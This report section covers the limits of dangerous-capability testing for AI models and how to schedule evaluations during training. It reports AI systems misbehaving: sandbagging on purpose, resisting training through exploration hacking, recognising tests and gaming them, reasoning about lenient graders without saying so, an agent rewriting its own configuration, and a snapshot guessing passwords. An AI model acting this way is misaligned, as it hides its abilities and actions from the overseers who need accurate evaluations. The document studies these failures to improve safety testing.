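A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. Anthropic dropped CyberGym, its test of whether models can reproduce known software flaws, because it was saturated.

Saturation is a particular problem for tests designed to rule out a hazard. If a model cannot do an easy task that the hazard requires, it probably cannot do the rest, but success on the easy task is a poor guide to whether it can. Anthropic once used a set of AI research tasks this way. Opus 5 exceeded the thresholds for top human performance on all but two of them, so the set no longer provided evidence that the model fell short of dangerous ability. In one task, it made a piece of code run 449 times faster, when a 300-fold improvement was considered equivalent to 40 hours of human work. Anthropic based its conclusion about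 the model's research ability mainly on its staff's experience of working with it. Anthropic (2026) had already said in February that ruling out this risk required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Tests of hacking fell behind even faster. Cheng and colleagues report that when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, no public test of writing exploits was hard enough to measure the model's skill. They had to ask the model to find unknown flaws in real software and exploit them, which demonstrated the skill but did not measure it precisely. Two harder tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, appeared over the following month. A learner that improves quickly could easily have a period when its developer has no adequate test for its most dangerous skill.

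### Getting a model's best performance

Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, as observing that models which fail without tools often succeed with better support. On ExploitBench's public scoreboard, for example, one of Mythos Preview's competitors wrote complete exploits for 2 of 41 flaws, but only with a proprietary program that organised its work. None of the competitors wrote any with the standard program.

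The scoring rule can also understate a skill. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview broke into 226 targets but exploited the intended flaw in only 157 of them. Counting only those 157 makes sense for comparing models on the same flaws, but a computer's owner would care about all 226.

*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) describes a developer's test result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because someone with more computing power or better ideas may get more out of the same model. Even careful developers miss simple improvements. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had not used basic techniques such as letting the model reason before answering or taking the best of several answers.

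Filtering makes elicitation more important because a filtered learner may have most of a skill but lack practice with the test's format. Maiwald and colleagues' filtered protein model improved by half on viral proteins after practising on harmless ones, and one of Qu's models needed only a few example chains to get started. Testers should therefore give a copy of a filtered learner some extra training before they conclude that it lacks a skill.

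### Models that underperform or recognize a test

A model can also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an experiment in which models took a general knowledge exam and were then told to aim for particular scores. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were better at hiding what they knew.

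Those models were doing as they were told, but *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that models may underperform without special training if the prompt suggests that a high score will have unwelcome consequences. On coding tasks, however, the models wrote that they intended to underperform and then produced correct code. This is somewhat reassuring for tests of hacking, which also require working code, although a more capable model might be better at carrying out its intention.

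Further training usually brings out a skill that a model is hiding, but it can fail. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) describes models that were taught to avoid the actions that would earn a reward, which left reinforcement learning with nothing to reinforce. The models resisted training on biosecurity and AI research tasks but performed normally on unrelated ones. The experiment shows that models can resist training when taught to, but it doesn't show that ordinary models attempt it.

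Anthropic looked for sandbagging in 850 records of Opus 5 taking dangerous-capability tests. Another model flagged 18 of them as suspicious or strange. In 16 of those, Opus 5 had found a way to gain extra points but decided that using it would be cheating or would defeat the purpose of the task. Anthropic found no sign of sandbagging that would have affected the results. But the audit relied on what Opus 5 wrote, and models do not write down everything that influences them. In an accounting task, for example, Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text and found Opus 5 considering how lenient a grader might be, although the model's written reasoning did not mention a grader.

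A model that hides a skill only during tests has to recognize when it is being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) note in *EvalDetectBench* that leading models often can, and provide a way to measure how recognizable a particular test is. The AI Security Institute found that Opus 5 mentioned that it might be in a test in only 9.8% of runs of one evaluation. But when the Institute showed it pairs of real and imitation records and asked it to pick the real one, it was right 95% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.7.

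Nobody knows how much this recognition changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing a model's thoughts about being tested changed how often it acted covertly, and another in which doing so had little or no effect on models' answers. Recognition can also raise a score. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 guessed it was being given a particular web-research test and got around the test instead of doing the research.

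A model's ability to recognize that it is being tested is probably a bigger problem for tests of disposition than for tests of capability. It can pass a disposition test by behaving well only while it is being watched. To spoil a capability test, it would have to recognize the test, aim for a low score and fail convincingly.

### What a clean result can rule out

Suppose that none of these problems arises, and a model fails a hazardous task in all 300 independent trials. If its true success rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest rate at which the probability is still 5% is

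p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%.

The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is at most about 1%. The "rule of three" is a quicker way to get the same answer. It puts the limit at about 3/n after n trials without a success. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) explains that medical researchers use the rule for complications that have not yet occurred.

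Even a 1% success rate can be dangerous if an attacker can try many times, as the first section showed. The table shows how this risk depends on the number of tries.

| Trials without a success | Highest plausible success rate | Chance of a success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 5,840 | 0.05% | 5% |

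After 100 clean trials, an attacker who makes 100 attempts could still have a 95% chance of success. The same is true for any number of clean trials if the attacker makes as many attempts. To put an upper limit of 5% on the attacker's chance, the testers need about 58 clean trials for each attempt the attacker can make.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) warns against treating repeated attempts at one task as independent. If a model fails ten tasks 30 times each, the testers have learned a lot about those ten tasks, but they have sampled only ten of the similar tasks they might have chosen. The model could still do up to 26% of the others.

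The more hazards testers check for, the more likely they are to miss at least one. If a model had a 1% success rate on each of 20 hazards, and testers ran 300 trials for each, they would have a 63% chance of seeing no successes on at least one hazard. Doubling the trials to 600 per hazard would reduce this chance to about 5%.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to either 1% or 0.5% of prompts, and both rates seem equally likely. If 520 prompts produce no harmful answers, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. A clean result is weaker evidence when the harm is rarer. If the possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result reduces the probability of the higher rate only to about 44%.

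Better elicitation can provide far more evidence than additional trials. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a skilled team would succeed 90% of the time against the riskier model but only 10% of the time against the safer one. A single failure by this team reduces the probability of the riskier model from 50% to 10%. A standard set of prompts with a harm rate of 0.1% would need about 4,400 clean trials to produce the same reduction. A team that succeeded equally often against both models would provide no evidence about which one was being tested, however high its success rate.

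### A training loop with tests in it

All of these results describe the learner on the day of the test. Sheth and colleagues call for checking open-ended learners repeatedly, with harder tests as their abilities grow. Changes can go unnoticed between checks. Sheth and colleagues recount a report in which an agent built with the OpenClaw software scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and its owner noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later.

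A developer can build tests into the training process. Before training begins, the developer chooses the hazards, writes test tasks for each one and keeps these tasks separate from the curriculum. The developer also sets two scores for each hazard, an alert level that calls for investigation and a higher stop level. Training then follows these steps:

1. Generate a batch of tasks suited to the learner's current abilities.
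2. Discard any task that the filter classes as hazardous or that closely resembles a test task.
3. Train the learner on the remaining tasks.
4. Save the learner, the generator's settings and the record of past tasks.
5. After a fixed number of batches, copy the learner, elicit the copy's best performance on the hazard tests, and delete the copy.
6. If every score is below its alert level, return to step 1. If a score is between the two levels, pause, test more thoroughly and look for the cause. If a score reaches the stop level, roll back to an earlier version with acceptable scores and change the filter or generator before continuing.

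Testing a copy of the learner matters because elicitation may include extra training, which would otherwise teach the original the hazardous skill. Step 4 saves more than the learner because an open-ended system's earlier state is hard to recreate, as Sheth and colleagues point out. Rolling back the learner without changing the curriculum might also produce the same skill again.

If a developer keeps rolling back and retesting until a version passes, a version with the hazardous skill may pass by luck. Suppose a version passes only if it fails all 300 trials of hazardous tasks, and every new version has a true success rate of 0.5%. Each version then has a 22% chance of passing, so there is a 72% chance that at least one of the first five will pass. The developer should therefore test the chosen version again with new tasks.

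Test tasks must never enter the curriculum, because training on them would teach the learner the skill the developer wants to avoid. It would also make the score misleading, because the learner might remember the answers to those tasks without being able to do others like them, or learn to fail them if failure earned a reward. Even a generator that sees only the test scores could learn to produce tasks that lower those scores without reducing the underlying skill. A developer who uses test results to steer the generator therefore needs a second set of tests that the generator gets no information about.

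Published tests are hard to keep out of training data, so some evaluators use unpublished material or recent events. For one test of simulated cryptocurrency theft, Cheng and colleagues chose 12 attacks that became public only after every tested model's training data ended.

### How often to test

The right interval between tests depends on how quickly a skill can grow. Suppose a learner succeeds at a hazardous task 0.1% of the time on day 0, and the odds of success double every day. The success rate reaches 0.8% on day 3, 6% on day 6, 20% on day 8 and 94% on day 14. The developer has set the alert level at 5% and the stop level at 20%.

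| Test schedule | First test above the alert level | Success rate on that day |
|---|---|---|
| Every two days from day 0 | Day 6 | 6% |
| Weekly from day 0 | Day 7 | 11% |
| Weekly from day 3 | Day 10 | 51% |
| Every two weeks from day 0 | Day 14 | 94% |

When the developer tests every two weeks, one test shows almost no sign of the skill and the next shows a learner that nearly always succeeds. Weekly tests may detect the skill before the score reaches the stop level or well after, depending on the day testing starts. The score takes about two and a quarter days to rise from the alert level to the stop level, so tests must be closer together than that to guarantee a warning between the two.

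Growth this fast is an assumption, but it is plausible for tasks with many steps, such as the ten-step exploit in an earlier section, because improvements at each step multiply. Tests that give credit for intermediate steps can therefore provide an earlier warning. For example, Opus 4.7 rarely completed a Firefox exploit but gained partial control of the program far more often.

A developer can use harmless skills that the learner acquired earlier to estimate how fast a new skill will grow, although the new skill might grow faster. It makes more sense to schedule tests by the amount of training than by the number of days, since a developer who doubles the number of computers may double the amount of training in a day. It also makes sense to run extra tests after any major change to the generator, the tools or the training method. Quick automated tests can run often, and experts can run longer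 tests when the scores begin to rise.

### What developers and rules require

Anthropic says it generally evaluates multiple snapshots throughout training. It bases its final decision on the version it plans to release and the trend leading up to it. This is close to the loop above, but the amount of testing varies between models. For Opus 5, Anthropic skipped biological tests with human experts because it judged that the model did not advance beyond Mythos 5. It ran the AI research tests on an earlier snapshot that it considered representative of the final model.

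Anthropic once aimed to test every three months, but in 2024 it reported finishing one round three days late and extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed elicitation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), full testing later became due after six months of additional training or a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of the scale of training. An early version of the policy called for a safety buffer covering a sixfold increase in scale, but Anthropic admitted that its methods could not predict such a buffer with confidence.

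A fixed six-month interval between tests seems far too long for a system that trains continuously. In Cheng and colleagues' cryptocurrency test, the total amount that Anthropic's newest models could steal doubled every 0.7 months on average, which would mean eight or nine doublings in six months. However, that trend compares different models at their release, so it doesn't measure how fast a single learner improves.

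Anthropic has also changed its policy on what happens after a bad result. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version committed Anthropic to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and under the April version the company remains free to pause even when the policy does not require it. For the loop above, a commitment to stop at a particular score would be much stronger than the freedom to do so.

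The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a voluntary way to meet their obligations under the AI Act. The European Commission can enforce those obligations from 2 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The code's chapter on severe risks, available on Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, applies only to the most advanced models and requires two levels of testing.

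Developers must run lighter evaluations at suitable "trigger points" throughout a model's life. They choose and justify these points themselves, and may define them by time, computing power or stage of development. They must also complete a full assessment before release, in which their elicitation has to match what a relevant attacker could achieve and reduce the risk of sandbagging. The tests must include open-ended exploration, which partly addresses hazards that nobody listed. Developers also have to leave a safety margin for weak elicitation and for improvements after the test.

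The code suits a model that changes in occasional releases better than one that learns continuously. A developer who deliberately changes a released model enough to undermine its safety case must complete a new full assessment before putting the changed version on the market. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. A learner that acquired important skills every week would change several times before the testers finished, so its developer would have to release occasional fixed versions or keep it away from users.

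### Why filter as well

An evaluation can detect a skill only after the learner has acquired it. By then, someone could steal the learner's parameters, or the learner could use the skill, as the Opus 5 snapshot did when it guessed passwords. The skill is also hard to remove, because later training often hides an ability without deleting it. These are good reasons to filter first, especially when a hazard depends on obscure facts that the learner could not work out from other tasks.

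Filtering can also make testing more effective by slowing the growth of a skill. In the example above, suppose a filter makes the odds of success double every two days instead of every day. The success rate on day 14 is then 11% instead of 94%, so even the developer who tests every two weeks gets a warning before the skill reaches the stop level.

The main argument against filtering is that blocking the components of a hazardous skill removes useful training, and a developer who trusts the filter too much may test less often. Removing rare biological facts is easier to justify than removing debugging, which software engineers need every day. The developer can use the tests to check whether the filter is worth keeping, ideally by training a small copy of the system without it for comparison. If the hazardous skill grows just as quickly in both, the filter is removing useful tasks without delaying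 the skill.
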